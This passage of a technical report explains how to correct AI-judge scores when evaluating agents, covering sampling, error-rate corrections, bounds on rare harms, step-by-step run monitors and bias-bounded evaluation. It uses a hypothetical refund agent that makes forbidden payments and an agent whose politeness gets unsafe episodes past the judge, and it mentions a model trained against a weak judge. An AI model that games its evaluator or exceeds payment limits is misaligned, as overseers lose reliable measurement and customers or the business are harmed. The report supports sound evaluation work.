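Stratified sampling worked better. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with the roughly 2.8 points that the usual formula gives for a simple random sample. Without using a judge, this reduced the error as much as adding a quarter more labels would. The stated confidence doesn't need to be accurate, as long as some groups have a higher share of right answers than others.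 But taking the same number of labels from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in a few large groups. The shop could group its requests by type and refund amount and sample them the same way.

### When the judge's error rates change

One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that the labels can come from a set with a different share of good episodes. Suppose the shop tests a new agent that complies only half the time, and the judge recognises each kind of episode as well as before. The judge will pass 84% of episodes. With the old error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction correctly gives 50%, but prediction-powered inference with the old labels still subtracts 5 points and gives 79%. Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction for this reason.

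The advantage disappears if the new agent also changes how often the judge errs. Suppose the shop's new agent complies 90% of the time, as before, but is more polite, so the judge passes 90% of unsafe episodes instead of 70%. The judge's score is now 97%, and correcting it with the old error rates still gives 97%. Something similar happened gradually when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against a weak judge.

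Comparing two agents with one shared set of error rates is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any mismatch between the shared rates and the real ones carries over into the comparison, divided by the same small number that magnified the errors in Im's case. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows estimates of this gap based on judgments by Mistral Large.

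| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse, and the result still looked certain. Only the last method got the direction right, but even its interval missed the true figure. A careful user would have seen a warning sign in the judge's divisor, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

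The shared correction can be wrong even when no warning appears. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference between their divisors could have been zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and divisor for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when these figures look bad. Error rates can also vary within one agent's work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets them differ between groups of outputs, but each group then needs its own labels.

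### Harms too rare to measure

If people check n randomly chosen episodes and find no violation, the true violation rate may still be above zero. The largest rate r compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes r about 3/n. After 300 clean episodes, the agent could still be making forbidden payments in 1% of episodes. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean episodes.

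An AI judge can read 3,000 episodes in place of people, but if it finds no violations, that is weaker evidence than if people had found none. If the judge catches only 30% of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 0.1% to 0.33%. The shop's 30% estimate comes from just ten unsafe episodes, and the true figure could be as low as 7%, which would raise the bound to about 1.5%.

False alarms can also make the corrected rate unreliable when unsafe episodes are rare. Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 is unsafe, and the judge flags 30% of the unsafe episodes and 2% of the safe ones. It will flag 2.03% of all episodes, nearly all of them wrongly. If the false-alarm rate is estimated at 1.9% instead of 2%, the correction gives an unsafe rate of about 0.46%, more than four times the true rate. An estimate of 2.1% makes the corrected rate negative. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within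 a tenth of a percentage point would take roughly 75,000 labelled safe episodes.

For rare harms, the judge is more useful for finding cases than for estimating a rate. Out of 100,000 episodes, it would flag about 2,000, and staff could read them all. If they confirmed 30 violations and found none in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged episodes, the total would be between 30 and about 130. That range is wide, but it depends only on the staff's verdicts.

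### Guarantees for alarms and for edits

Some methods control a particular kind of error instead of correcting an average. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) addresses false alarms while an agent is still working. A verifier, such as an AI judge, scores the run after every step so that runs that are going wrong can be stopped. With 20 independent checks and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, 64% of good runs would trigger at least one.

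At each step of a run, E-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. It learns this ratio from labelled runs. It then takes other labelled runs that succeeded, records the highest ratio each one reached at any step, and sets the threshold for stopping a run near the top of those values. This guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled runs, that the method will stop at most a share α of successful runs, however many steps they take.

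The method needs enough successful runs, n, to satisfy (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. With both α and δ at 5%, that means at least 59 runs, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. With fewer, it sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm. This still satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't show that the method catches any failures. How many it catches depends on the verifier. Across six datasets, the method caught more failures than the simpler rules that Sadhuka and colleagues compared it with.

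A safety team would probably prefer a limit on missed failures, which the method can provide if the two kinds of run swap roles. It then needs 59 failed runs, so the team would have to label about 5,900 runs if 1% of them fail. In either form, the guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the labelled ones, so a new agent or a change in customers' requests would void it.

Bias-bounded evaluation, which Feuer and colleagues published in March 2026, is the method that shrinks a judge's scores and adds noise to them. For a chosen tolerance τ and probability δ, it guarantees that

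P(scores before and after a random edit differ by more than τ) ≤ δ.

The proof requires that, after the shrinking, an edit typically moves the scores by less than τ × √(δ/2), which is a tenth of the tolerance τ if δ is 2%. If reformatting typically moves the scores by 0.2 before the shrinking and the tolerance is 0.5, that movement has to fall below 0.05. The method would then have to shrink all differences between scores, including those that reflect quality, to less than a quarter of their size.

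The guarantee comes from the shrinking. Under the proof's conditions, it would hold without any noise, and the noise can only push the two sets of scores further apart. Feuer and colleagues state that the "ideal judgment" they protect is the one the judge would have given without the bias, which may be wrong. A judge that failed to account for the $200 limit could pass the $400 refund, and the guarantee would still hold in full.

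### The labels set the target

Every correction treats the human labels as the truth, so the corrected score inherits any errors in them. Two reviewers who are each right 91% of the time, independently of each other, would agree on about 84% of episodes, as Im's annotators did on the task label. If an agent complies in 95% of episodes, one such reviewer would label 87% as compliant. More judge verdicts would only narrow the interval around 87%. Adding a second reviewer and discussing disagreements would help more, at least with mistakes that the two don't share.

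The labels also determine which property the corrected score measures. Im's small judge passed about 95% of episodes. Correcting that rate gives 56.8% with the task labels, 68.8% with the policy labels, and 55.6% with the labels for whether a database write was right. The judge's verdicts are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the human labels.

Correcting for a known bias requires a similar decision about what counts as quality. For example, a judge's verdicts alone can't show whether a longer answer is better or just padded. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes the effect of length from a judge's rankings. The method helped when length was unrelated to the reference ranking. But on chatbot answers whose reference ranking rewarded detail, the share of the two best answers that the judge found fell from 58% to 52%.

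Correcting a score does not change which property it measures. If the shop's reviewers label whether each customer was satisfied, the corrected score will estimate customer satisfaction, and the customer who received $400 would presumably be labeled satisfied.
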